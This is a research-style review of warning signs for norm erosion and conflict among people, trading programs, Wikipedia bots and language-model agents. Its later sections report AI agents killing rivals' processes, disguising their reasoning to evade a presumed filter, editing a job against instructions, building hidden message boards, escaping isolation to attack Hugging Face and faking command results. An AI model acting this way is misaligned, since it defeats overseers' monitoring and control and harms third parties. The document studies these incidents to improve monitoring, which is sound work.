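The AUC is less impressive than it looks, because most players finished as they started. Of the 1,527 players who started high, 1,055 finished high, and of the 1,064 who started low, 869 finished low. Predicting each player's finish from round 1 alone would have correctly identified 84% of the high finishers and 65% of the low finishers. The three-round model identified 84% and 70%. If both calculations define a high finish in the same way, two more rounds of observation and a statistical model improved only the identification of low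 finishers, by five percentage points.

The 472 players who started high and finished low are more relevant to detecting norm erosion. Papamichalis and colleagues fitted another model to predict which high contributors would drop to the low group in the next round, and it reached an AUC of 0.71. The strongest predictor was the average contribution of the rest of the group, with each additional lempira reducing a player's odds of dropping by about 39%. This is consistent with conditional cooperation and is the study's best evidence for a warning sign of erosion, although it gives only one round of notice.

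The researchers also looked for a critical mass. When about 60% of a village's players began by contributing more than 5.75 lempiras, the village had an even chance of ending with high contributions, and the chance rose steeply with that share. They suggest 60% as a target for anyone trying to establish cooperation, but about half the villages at that share would still be expected to fall short.

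It is less clear that groups cross a threshold at all. Papamichalis and colleagues call 5.75 lempiras a tipping point, yet players below it tended to give more in the next round and players above it tended to give less. Giving therefore tended to move toward 5.75, whereas a tipping point would push it further away. In the researchers' model, a population can still split around such a point, but the split could also reflect lasting differences between people, which an observer could measure at the start.

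Estimates of how strongly players influence one another also disagree. In one model, the others' previous contributions had almost no effect on what a player gave. In another, designed to isolate cause and effect, players matched a change in the others' average almost one for one. The first estimate implies that bad behaviour would barely spread, while the second implies that the effect of one bad round would carry over almost undiminished and a group would hardly recover by itself.

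### Whether AI agents have norms to erode

Norm erosion requires a rule that agents follow partly because others follow it. Agents can behave alike for other reasons. For example, ten agents might each send at most 100 requests an hour only because the server rejects any more. Removing that limit would change their behaviour at once, with no gradual decline to detect.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes tests for whether a shared behaviour is a norm or a result of the situation's structure. The researcher removes the agents' means of rewarding or punishing each other to see whether the behaviour disappears, and also runs the system many times. If every group settles on the same behaviour, the structure of the situation probably dictates it. If similar groups settle on different behaviours, as countries do when choosing which side of the road to drive on,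 the behaviour is a norm.

Experiments on imitation show how structural pressure can make cooperation disappear. Vallinder and Hughes studied how strategies evolve from one generation of AI agents to the next in small populations playing two-player games, where generosity can survive because players have reputations. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied larger groups with anonymous members in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for a public goods game and two other social dilemmas, first in words and then as code. Half the strategies were for users who wanted the group to do well, and half for users who put themselves first.

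The researchers then simulated 512 users in groups of 4 or 64. After each generation of games, every user compared payoffs with a randomly chosen user and might copy that user's model and attitude. The probability of copying was

1/(1 + e^(−gap))

where the gap is the other user's payoff minus one's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bias is mild. Users copied an equally successful peer half the time, and one who was ahead by 0.1 only 52.5% of the time. Even so, in the larger groups the populations converged on selfish strategies and low total payoffs.

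The payoffs explain much of the effect of group size. In this public goods game, a contribution costs one unit and returns 2/n to the contributor in a group of n, so the contributor's net loss is 0.5 units in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64. Agents could also see only how many others had cooperated. One defector among 64 barely changes that number, so the others can hardly respond to it.

Each strategy was a fixed program in these simulations, and cooperation declined because users replaced one program with another. A monitor that compared each agent with its own past behaviour would have missed the decline, while one that counted how many users had chosen selfish instructions could have followed it. Willis and colleagues describe where populations end up, not how long they take to get there, so we can't infer the lead time from their results.

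### Punishment and voting in a shared fishery

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied agents that fish from a common lake. The fish population regrows between rounds, and every agent must eat. Agents can pay to punish others who take too much. They have no formula for their payoffs, so they must learn the consequences of their actions from experience.

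The researchers first simulated ten agents that followed simple formulas instead of using a language model. When they disabled punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation collapsed and the fish ran out faster. By Anagnou and Salge's test, this means punishment was sustaining the restraint. But the researchers had programmed these agents to respond to punishment, so the result is weak evidence of how language models would behave.

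They used language models to test two other ways of sustaining a norm. Agents could learn from the results of more successful peers, or they could propose harvesting rules in plain language and vote for one that everyone would see. They ran DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B for up to 50 rounds, ten times in each condition.

| What the agents could do | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
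| Learn from peers only | 17.6 |
| Vote on a rule only | 27.1 |

Voting especially helped groups that began with selfish instructions, which survived for 38 rounds on average with voting alone. Adding peer learning sometimes made these groups less stable, perhaps because agents copied whoever had recently caught the most. The benefit of voting also depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 17 rounds, while groups using other models averaged 32.

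A run could end early without any norm eroding, because it stopped either when the fish ran out or when the first agent starved. Some groups with altruistic instructions took too little from a lake with plenty of fish and went hungry. Anyone using survival time to test a warning sign would need to separate these groups from those that overfished.

Gupta and colleagues also observed that under weak penalties, behaviour could look stable early and diverge only after losses had accumulated. Their growth rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a lake starts full with 100 units of fish, the stock regrows by at most 5 units a round, and ten agents together take 6 units every round. About half the fish remain after 30 rounds, and none remain after round 52.

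The agents' catches would look the same for 51 rounds. But in this model the catch is proportional to both effort and the remaining stock, so the agents would need twice as much effort by round 30 to catch the same amount. A monitor that tracked the stock or the effort could give more than 20 rounds of warning. The equivalent for agents on a server might be the number of attempts they need to complete a job.

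### The timing of the first defection

People who play a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas often cooperate at first and defect near the end of each game. As cooperation unravels from one game to the next, the first defection comes earlier. The round of first defection is an attractive warning sign because an observer needs to record only one number per game.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, looked for the same pattern in five small open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B are ordinary instruction-following models, while Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reason at length before answering. Five copies of the same model formed a society, and in each episode every pair played ten rounds. Agents could not recognise earlier partners, but they saw anonymous totals of past cooperation and defection.

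The first defection was a less clear sign of unravelling in the agents than it is in people. Some agents switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting, and others defected early, apparently at random. Suppose one agent defects in round 1 and cooperates for the next nine rounds, while another cooperates for seven rounds and then defects until the end. Only the second agent's cooperation has broken down, but the first agent defected earlier. The share of defections over the last few rounds would distinguish them.

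The timing of the first defection still helped to describe how societies differed. When Jung and colleagues reminded a reasoning model that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score, cooperation lasted longer and the first defection came later. They did not test whether an early first defection in one episode predicted a collapse in later ones, so researchers can use this measure to describe unravelling but not yet to forecast it.

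### Critical slowing down in a simulated town

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a rare attempt to measure critical slowing down in a community of language-model agents. Its simulated world, CIVA, normally starts with 25 residents, each run by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Three factories together produce up to 25 units of resources a day. Each resident needs about one unit a day to stay alive and starts with about eight.

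Every day, the residents exchange messages and choose what to do. They can work, explore, give resources away, invest in creating a new resident or attack each other. A successful attacker removes the victim from the town and takes everything it owned. Attacks by richer residents are more likely to succeed.

Zhang and colleagues changed the agents' values through their prompts. For example, they instructed agents without benevolence to disregard other people's wellbeing. When all the agents had these instructions, the population quickly collapsed. The researchers found similar population trends when they replaced GPT-4o with a Mistral model.

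To measure how close a town was to collapse, they calculated a drift function, which gives the average change in population by the next day for each population size. If towns of 15 residents grow on average, the function is positive at 15. It crosses zero at a stable population and at a smaller one below which the town tends to collapse. Dai and colleagues located the same two points for their yeast. The difference between the two sizes is roughly the number of residents a stable town can lose and still be likely to recover.

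Zhang and colleagues then calculated the lag-1 autocorrelation of the population, the usual indicator of slow recovery. For this analysis, they started towns with 3 to 33 residents and gave each resident a 50% chance of receiving the altered values. The last column below shows the autocorrelation converted into the time a disturbance would take to halve if it faded exponentially.

| Value removed | Distance between equilibria | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Days for a disturbance to halve |
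|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 16 |
| None (baseline) | 19.0 | 0.985 | 46 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 63 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 99 |

The four conditions were in exactly the order the theory predicts, with higher autocorrelation in towns that had less room to lose residents. A perfect match would happen by chance about one time in 24, although both measurements come from the same simulations and so are not independent.

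This is evidence that fragile towns fluctuate differently from robust ones. But like the yeast experiment, the study compared separate populations under fixed conditions and did not follow one towards collapse, so it did not test whether the fluctuations can warn of a collapse. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the autocorrelation only from towns that did not collapse, which excluded the towns where a warning would have mattered. And because they used the prompt to remove benevolence from the start, no norm eroded during the simulation.

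Trends probably inflated the figures as well. The researchers measured each day's deviation from the mean population, and they don't describe removing trends. A town that starts with 3 residents and grows steadily will be below the mean for many days in a row and then above it for many more. If it grows at a constant rate, the correlation between successive deviations is exactly 1, however quickly the town would recover from a real disturbance. The times in the table suggest the same problem, since a disturbance at baseline would take 46 days to halve, about as long as the study's simulations lasted on average.

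The trend is partly valid, since a town that starts far from its stable population and approaches it slowly is recovering slowly. Zhang and colleagues noticed such slow approaches in towns without benevolence or power. But the stable population differs between conditions, so towns that started at the same size were different distances from it. The slope of the drift function at the stable population would be a cleaner measurement because it gives the speed of recovery directly, and the researchers already had the data to calculate it.

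Even if the figures are right, an overseer watching one town could hardly use them. The comparison used 5,320 pairs of consecutive days per condition. The overseer would need about 2,700 days of data before the change and another 2,700 after it to detect a rise from 0.985 to 0.993 at two standard errors, but the simulations ran for at most 100 days. The method is more practical before deployment, when a developer can simulate many copies of a system under two sets of instructions and choose the set that produces faster recovery.

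### Herding around early choices

Agents may also abandon a good practice because another one has become popular, even when nobody gains by free-riding. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It adapted the Music Lab experiment, in which people chose songs to download while seeing how often others had downloaded them.

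Agents saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one group of 1,440 agents chose without any information about the others, so their choices measured each song's own appeal. Another 16 groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had already received. In half of these groups, the most popular songs also appeared at the top of the list.

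Small early leads often decided which songs became popular. The researchers compared the choices of the first 30 agents in each group with those of the 690 who came later. Early choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' own appeal did for all 13 models when the list was sorted by popularity, and for 12 of the 13 when the order was random. In the human data, this was true only when the list was sorted.

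This is a true forecast, because the early choices are separate from the later ones they predict. An observer could have made it after seeing about 4% of each group. The observer would also have needed the current group's record, because identical groups of the same model often ended up with different favourites.

Hashemi and colleagues found that the model populations were less able than people to correct a bad start. In Music Lab, people's later choices gradually moved back towards the better songs. The comparison is only approximate, since people listened to music and agents read lyrics, but it suggests that an overseer shouldn't count on a group of agents to recover from early errors without help. Models with higher scores on general ability tests were less prone to herding, and GPT-5's choices strayed from the songs' own appeal about as much as people's did.

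The song experiment is a mild test case, because an agent loses nothing by recommending a bad song. An agent that sees others ignoring a rate limit may have both an example to follow and something to gain by following it. How these two pressures combine is an open question, but the song experiment suggests that a public count of breaches could encourage more of them.

### Which signs have predicted anything

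Early behaviour has the best record of predicting later behaviour. In Honduras, a player's first contributions predicted the last one, and in the song experiment, the first 30 agents' choices predicted what hundreds of others would prefer. Both results are reasons to measure cooperation from the start, before any decline. But early measurements can miss erosion, because cooperation can still decline in a group that starts well.

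For that case, the only warning sign that has been tested is how much the rest of the group has recently contributed, and it was tested on people. No comparable test has been done for autocorrelation, the first defection or the content of the rules voted on among AI agents. If agents decide simultaneously, as identical copies often do, even the recent behaviour of others may give no warning.

Zhang and colleagues may already have the data for a better test. They used GPT-5 to label acts such as betrayal and deception in the logs of their simulated towns, three days at a time, but reported only totals for whole runs. Researchers could compare towns that began with the same values and number of residents, and check whether those that later collapsed had more betrayals in the first week. Because residents start with about a week's resources, any difference would appear before most of them could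 starve.

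## Conflicts recorded between automated systems in use

Automated systems were undoing each other's work long before AI agents existed. Wikipedia stores every version of every article, so anyone can reconstruct how its editing bots, programs that make routine changes, undid one another's edits. Exchanges keep similarly detailed records of orders and trades. Researchers have gone back through these logs to see what an observer could have known beforehand, although nobody set up the cases to test a warning sign.

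### Reverts between Wikipedia bots

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, followed the bots on 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. They counted a revert each time a bot undid another bot's edit by restoring an earlier version of the article. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the ten years, while the average human editor reverted other people 3 times. The bots' average was 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia and 24 on the German edition. Bots were also more likely than people to reciprocate reverts, and some pairs kept reverting each other for years. The researchers suggested that this happened because volunteers write and run their bots separately, with no formal way to coordinate them.

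The Guardian's *Study reveals bot-on-bot editing wars raging on Wikipedia's pages* (2017) describes two bots, Xqbot and Darknessbot, that clashed over 3,629 articles in 2009 and 2010. Xqbot undid more than 2,000 of Darknessbot's edits, and Darknessbot undid more than 1,700 of Xqbot's. That averages about one revert per article, and a retaliation loop needs at least two. On nearly all of these pages, one bot must have undone the other's edit once, with no revert in return.

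In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) replicated the study and found the same problem throughout the data. They read the histories of individual pages, then sorted the reverts by their edit summaries, the short notes that explain each change. Most of the supposed fights were "routine, productive, even collaborative work".

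Two bots can appear to be in conflict when both are correctly maintaining redirects, which send readers who type an alternative name to the right article. If an editor renames the article, a bot points the redirect at the new name. If another editor later restores the old name, a second bot points the redirect back. This returns the redirect page to its earlier version, so the second bot's edit counts as a revert, although any disagreement was between the two people who chose the names.

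In many other reverts, bots were updating the links between an article and its counterparts in other languages as people renamed or merged pages. Geiger and Halfaker also found real conflicts, in which bots with incompatible rules kept changing the same pages, but these were a small minority.

Most alarms from a monitor that counted reversals on Wikipedia would therefore have been about maintenance. A better count would include only exchanges in which agent A undoes agent B's change to a file, B restores it, and A undoes it again, with no new instruction in between. The last condition is important for agents on a company server. If an engineer changes a setting in the morning and changes it back in the afternoon, two agents that are following instructions can appear to be in conflict.

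The time between reverts is another clue. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that bots typically took about a month to revert each other, whereas many human reverts came within minutes or a day. A month is plausible for a program that works through millions of articles before returning to the same one. Edit summaries were probably the most useful evidence, but they would be less reliable with AI agents, because an agent writes its own explanation and could describe sabotage as maintenance, while a Wikipedia bot attaches text that its owner wrote in advance.

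Conflicts between bots on Wikipedia provide little evidence about how a conflict behaves as it nears the point where it becomes irreversible. Administrators can block a bot, and anyone can restore an old version of a page, so even a real conflict does little permanent damage.

### The Flash Crash

Trading programs have less room for error. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply and largely recovered within about half an hour. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Much of it concerns the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

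The market was fragile before the crash began. Worries about Greek debt had pushed prices down all day, and by 2:30 p.m. the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. It finished in about 20 minutes, while the same company had taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts earlier that year.

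High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They avoid holding large positions, so they soon began selling too. As other buyers withdrew, these programs increasingly passed the same contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, which caused the fund's program to sell faster.

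Suppose each contract the fund sells changes hands N times within the next minute, including the first sale. This adds N contracts to the volume, and the program responds by selling another 0.09N. The feedback would sustain itself if this loop gain of 0.09N exceeded one, which happens when N is above about 11. The program would therefore be stable in a calm market with a few resales per contract, but dangerous once contracts started to circulate more. The real order could not grow without limit because it ended at 75,000 contracts.

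At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds because the orders already waiting would have pushed the price beyond a set range. The price had fallen by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to climb, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. The regulators say that selling pressure eased during the pause and buyers returned. That explanation is plausible and the timing supports it, but there is no comparable crash without a pause to test it against.

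The pause also didn't stop the disruption from spreading to individual shares. Many firms had switched off their programs for trading these shares when prices moved too far, and some shares lost nearly all their buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at least 60% away from the shares' prices moments earlier, some at a cent or less. The losses were partly reversible only because the exchanges had the authority to cancel these trades, which they did that evening.

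Later evidence complicates the official account. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the E-mini market by placing large orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. How much his orders contributed to the crash remains disputed.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, compared the day of the crash with the three days before it and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. Monitoring each firm separately for unusual behaviour would therefore have found nothing. The warning sign was that the firms as a group traded enormous volumes while no firm's holdings changed much. This sign became extreme only seconds before the pause in trading, and the official report does not establish how often it appears on days without a crash.

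### Whether VPIN gave a warning

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High-Frequency World*, argued that a measure of their own had given hours of notice. VPIN, the volume-synchronised probability of informed trading, estimates how one-sided trading has become. It divides trades into successive buckets of equal volume V, each a fiftieth of an average day's trading. For every bucket, it estimates how much of the volume came from traders eager to buy and how much from traders eager to sell. Over the last n buckets, usually 50,

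VPIN = Σ|buys − sells| ÷ (nV)

The result is zero if buying and selling balance in every bucket and one if every bucket is entirely one-sided. According to the theory, one-sided trading suggests that firms that stand ready to trade with anyone are dealing with people who know something they don't. The firms then lose money and may eventually withdraw, as many did on 6 May.

According to Easley and colleagues, VPIN entered the top 10% of its historical range at 11:55 a.m. on the day of the crash and the top 5% at 1:08 p.m. By 2:30, two minutes before the fund started selling, it had reached its highest level on record for the E-mini.

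The two earlier signals are weaker than they seem, because any measure is in the top 10% of its past values a tenth of the time. For VPIN, that is an average of five buckets a day. Only the record at 2:30 would have been remarkable, and Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) dispute it in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. In their reconstruction, VPIN reached its record after the crash. They also found that VPIN predicted short-term volatility poorly, and that most of its predictive power came from a mechanical link to how fast people were trading.

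A simplified example shows how such a link can arise. VPIN infers the direction of trades from price changes over short intervals, such as a minute. Suppose it labels each minute's volume entirely as buying or entirely as selling, at random and with equal odds. When trading is slow and ten minutes fill a bucket, most of the buys and sells cancel, leaving an average imbalance of 25%. If trading speeds up fivefold, two minutes fill a bucket and the average imbalance rises to 50%, which doubles VPIN even though buyers and sellers are as evenly matched as before.

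Easley and colleagues rejected the criticism in a published reply, and much of the argument concerns how to classify trades. But an alarm is hard to rely on if its timing depends on such choices, especially when the people who set it already know the date of the crash. An index of conflict between agents could have the same flaw. One precaution is to shuffle the order of actions in a busy log and recalculate the index. If it stays high, it reflects the amount of activity rather than agents' replies to each other.

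### Claude agents in a shared workspace

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published on 9 June, describes an unplanned conflict between AI agents. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 agents maths problems to solve. A fault in the surrounding software sometimes started several agents in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests to the model. Many of these agents killed the others' processes and tried to protect their own. They disguised the names of their processes, launched what they called "decoy" processes and wrote background scripts that killed duplicates.

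The maths agents behaved similarly to those in Anthropic's planned contest over a shared backend, but they had no conflicting instructions. Sharing a directory and a request limit was enough to cause the behaviour.

Some of the agents also wrongly assumed that a safety filter was scanning their reasoning for forbidden keywords and killing their processes, so they switched to what they called a "disguised vocabulary". A dispute over shared resources thus led agents to make their reasoning harder to read, which is a problem for any monitor that reads it. The agents weren't retaliating in the usual sense, since they blamed a filter rather than a rival. Anthropic reports no sign of long-term strategic evasion of oversight in the traffic it monitored, and the agents may have had no aim beyond finishing their maths.

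An automated system detected the conflict while reviewing stored records. Anthropic's risk assessment for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, describes the system. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 read a large share of the company's internal agent activity after the fact and flag about 1% of it. Other programs remove common false alarms and summarise the rest, and researchers read around 50 of the most worrying records each week. The process can find a conflict and help prevent the next one, but it isn't designed to stop one in progress.

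Anthropic does not state when the conflict took place, how many agents were involved or how long it went on before the review found it, so nobody outside the company can work out how much warning was possible. The earliest sign was the shared directory, which the agents were using before any of them had killed anything. A check at launch for two jobs in one directory could have caught the fault without any analysis of behaviour.

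The card describes such conflicts as very rare and reports one instance. It puts the wider group of problems, such as getting around restrictions, at less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the conflicts were rarer still. But this rate mostly reflects how seldom agents ended up in the same directory. A company that plans to put agents in shared workspaces needs to know how often they come into conflict once they share one. In the one recorded case, "many" agents did, which suggests a much higher rate.

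The same review found agents that cooperated when they shouldn't have. In one case, a human had told a supervising agent and its subordinate not to edit a running job, and both had acknowledged the instruction in writing. The subordinate then treated something the supervisor had said as permission to edit the job. A search for conflict between agents would have missed this case because neither agent obstructed the other.

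### The attack on Hugging Face

The same blind spot appeared on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Some exercises were impossible to solve as intended, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found one another through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages.

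METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They were seeking Hugging Face data that might help them fool the program that scored the exercises. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

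A monitor built to detect conflict would have detected little of it among these agents, which mostly cooperated. They thanked one another, shared their notes and divided up the work. They developed conventions such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting each other on shared systems. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances at their exercise but give the others useful information. METR adds that coordination sometimes failed and "broke down into conflicts", but these conflicts were a minor part of the agents' interactions, and resolving them would have made the attack more efficient.

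The attack resembles norm erosion more than retaliation. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. Many recognised that it was outside their task. Anderson cites an agent that justified continuing on the grounds that its peers were doing it, and notes that there is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the group. Anderson also cautions that the agents may have influenced one another less than this suggests, because they were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Most of the group may therefore have needed little persuading.

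OpenAI had plenty of time to act before agents first broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. The table counts back from that date, using dates from OpenAI's technical report and from METR.

| Date | What was visible | What OpenAI did | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | No halt reported | 46 |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Staff found the message board but let the test continue | 14 |
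| 5 July | An outage led staff to a takeover of Artifactory | Took it offline, then replaced it and blocked the known weaknesses | 6 |
| 8 July | Agents built a new message board | Nothing; the tests had resumed the day before | 3 |

OpenAI detected suspicious activity within its own systems on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The alert on 27 June came early enough to be useful, since two weeks is ample time to stop an evaluation. The staff on call knew about the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not learn of its significance, and a more sensitive indicator would not have solved that problem.

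Clearing the message board on 6 July didn't restore the earlier situation either. Agents rebuilt the board within two days, this time by hiding messages in folder names. According to OpenAI, these agents had been trained while the original board existed. They may have learned then that they could reach other agents, in which case deleting the messages didn't remove that knowledge.

METR counted 1,188 messages on the new board in its first three hours and 765 in the next three. An alarm based on accelerating activity might have indicated that the exchange was dying down, about two days before the attack. A much simpler rule that flagged any message at all would have worked better, because these agents were supposed to have no contact and the first message was already a breach.

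The attack also faded because a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators that METR had identified, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. METR could not establish why, but as far as anyone knows, it had nothing to do with oversight. Hugging Face took countermeasures a day later, and anyone who saw only those and the falling activity might credit them with most of the decline.

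### Quiet cases that go unreported

Detailed cases like these are good evidence of how a conflict can develop, but not of how often conflicts happen, because organisations rarely write reports about brief clashes between agents.

This gap distorts any estimate of how well a warning sign works. Suppose that in one year, 100 pairs of agents share a workspace by accident and one agent in each pair writes a script to kill the other's processes. In 5 of those cases, somebody loses important data. If companies publish only those 5, the script will seem to predict serious data loss perfectly, even though the other 95 scripts led to nothing serious. Boettiger and Hastings found the same bias in simulated populations selected because they had collapsed.

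Monitoring also biases the record toward long conflicts, which are easier to catch than short ones. For less common types of agent software, one of Anthropic's monitors read only 5% of the outputs that involved both reasoning and tools. If it picks outputs independently, it has a 95% chance of reading at least one revealing output from a conflict that leaves 60, a 23% chance for a conflict that leaves five, and a 5% chance for one that ends with a single command. The fastest lockouts, which matter most to anyone designing an alarm, are therefore the most likely to be missing from the record.

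Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. The number of recorded conflicts could therefore rise even if conflicts are no more frequent than before.

Agents can also falsify the record. In around 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had faked the result of a command. All the successful fakes it found were small tests, and the agents were trying to deceive the scoring program, not human investigators. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them. The reconstructed times were good enough to follow an attack that took days, but for a conflict that ends in minutes, an investigator would need exact times from a log that the agents can't alter.

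## How well escalation has been forecast

Published accounts of conflicts leave out most of the quiet cases, but a forecaster who commits to predictions in advance must account for both quiet and violent ones. Researchers have scored forecasts for wars, online arguments, and tasks that teams of AI agents attempt together. Each score needs to be compared with that of a very simple rule, because such a rule often does nearly as well as an elaborate model.

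### Wars

Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) run VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System. It forecasts monthly deaths in armed conflict up to 36 months ahead, both for countries and for small grid squares within Africa and the Middle East.

The organisers have also run competitions for other teams. In the first, entrants forecast how the number of deaths in Africa would change between October 2020 and March 2021. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* reports that a combination of all the entries did significantly better than the average entry. Beating the best single entry would have been more impressive, because part of the gain over the average entry is arithmetic. If errors are squared, the mean of several forecasts can never do worse than those forecasts do on average.

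For the second competition, 13 teams forecast the number of deaths in each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They had to submit by the end of June 2024, as one entry, *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), explains, so nobody could adjust a model to fit the outcome. Each team submitted a set of possible death counts instead of a single number. A standard way to score such a set is

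score = average |x − y| − ½ × average |x − x′|

where y is the actual number of deaths, and x and x′ are outcomes drawn from the set. Lower is better. Suppose a country has a one-in-four chance of 40 deaths next month and will otherwise have none. A team that submits 0, 0, 0 and 40 scores 2.5 if the month is peaceful and 22.5 if it isn't, which averages 7.5. A team that submits only zeros scores 0 or 40, which averages 10. The score therefore rewards a team for admitting that violence is possible, even when peace is more likely.

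In February 2025, PRIO reported interim results from the evaluation. The organisers' own benchmark, Conflictology, ranked first for both countries and smaller areas, ahead of more elaborate models. Conflictology uses a place's recent death counts as the range of possible future counts, with no information about politics, the economy or the news. Violence tends to persist, as it would if each attack made others more likely (a self-exciting process), but a lasting grievance would produce the same pattern.

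*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) and *The geometry of conflict* (2026) propose new models and measure them against the VIEWS forecasts. Given how well Conflictology did, new models should also have to beat a forecast based only on recent death counts.

Average scores can also hide failures to predict new wars. *Dynamic Attention* counts 57,166 deaths in Ukraine between August 2024 and July 2025, or about 4,800 a month. If we measure errors in deaths, a forecast for Ukraine that is wrong by 10% adds as much error in one month as predicting no deaths in 19 new conflicts that each kill 25 people. A model could therefore lead the rankings by tracking existing wars closely, even if it never predicted a new one.

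Mueller and Rauh, in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, concentrate on new wars in previously peaceful countries. These are so rare that a rule that always predicts peace will nearly always be right, but it will never give a warning. There is also no recent violence to extrapolate from, so Mueller and Rauh looked for information in the news. They reduced more than four million newspaper articles to a set of topics and used a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, to estimate each country's risk from them. They then modelled how a decision maker should use that risk to choose when to intervene.

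Like a peaceful country, two agents that have just started sharing a server have no past hostile acts to count, so a monitor would need other information, such as their instructions or what they write.

### The law of shrinking intervals

Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Pattern in Escalations in Insurgent and Terrorist Activity*, proposed that the timing of attacks alone could forecast how an insurgency would develop. They studied fatal attacks on foreign troops in the provinces of Afghanistan and Iraq, and found that the intervals between successive days with deaths roughly followed

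Tₙ = T₁n^(−b)

Here T₁ is the first interval, Tₙ is the nth, and b is the rate of escalation. The intervals stay constant if b is zero and shrink if b is positive. Johnson and colleagues explained the pattern as a race in which insurgents and soldiers keep adapting to each other.

For example, if the first interval is 100 days and the second is 62, then b = ln(100/62)/ln 2, or about 0.69. The tenth interval should then be about 20 days and the thirtieth just under 10. If b is one, the number of attacks grows exponentially with time. If b is greater than one, the formula predicts infinitely many attacks in a finite period, so it must eventually fail.

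The forecast is very sensitive to the first few intervals. If the second interval had been 80 days, the forecast for the thirtieth would be 33 days, but with a second interval of 45 days it would be only 2. Chance alone can produce differences of this size. When attacks happen at random at a constant average rate, the second interval is less than half the first one time in three, which gives a b above one even though the attacks aren't escalating. Estimating b from more intervals reduces this error but leaves less time for a warning to help.

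Johnson and colleagues also found that provinces with longer first intervals had higher values of b, which suggested that an analyst could forecast escalation from the first interval alone. But chance would produce some of this relationship, because an unusually long first interval makes the later ones look short by comparison. The sample also leaves out provinces where the violence stopped after one or two attacks, because b cannot be estimated from so few.

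In *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, Clauset and Gleditsch (2012) found a similar acceleration in attacks by terrorist groups around the world, but attributed it to the groups' growth. The severity of the attacks did not depend on a group's size or experience. If growth is the cause, shrinking intervals between attacks do not show that two sides are provoking each other. An overseer of agents could use the formula to describe the timing of events in a log, but not yet to warn of escalation.

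### Online arguments

Forecasting online arguments is closer to the hard problem, because the conversations begin politely. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) collected 1,270 conversations from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. It paired each conversation that ended in a personal attack with one from the same page that stayed civil. The task was to predict which conversation in each pair would turn hostile, using only the first comment and first reply of each.

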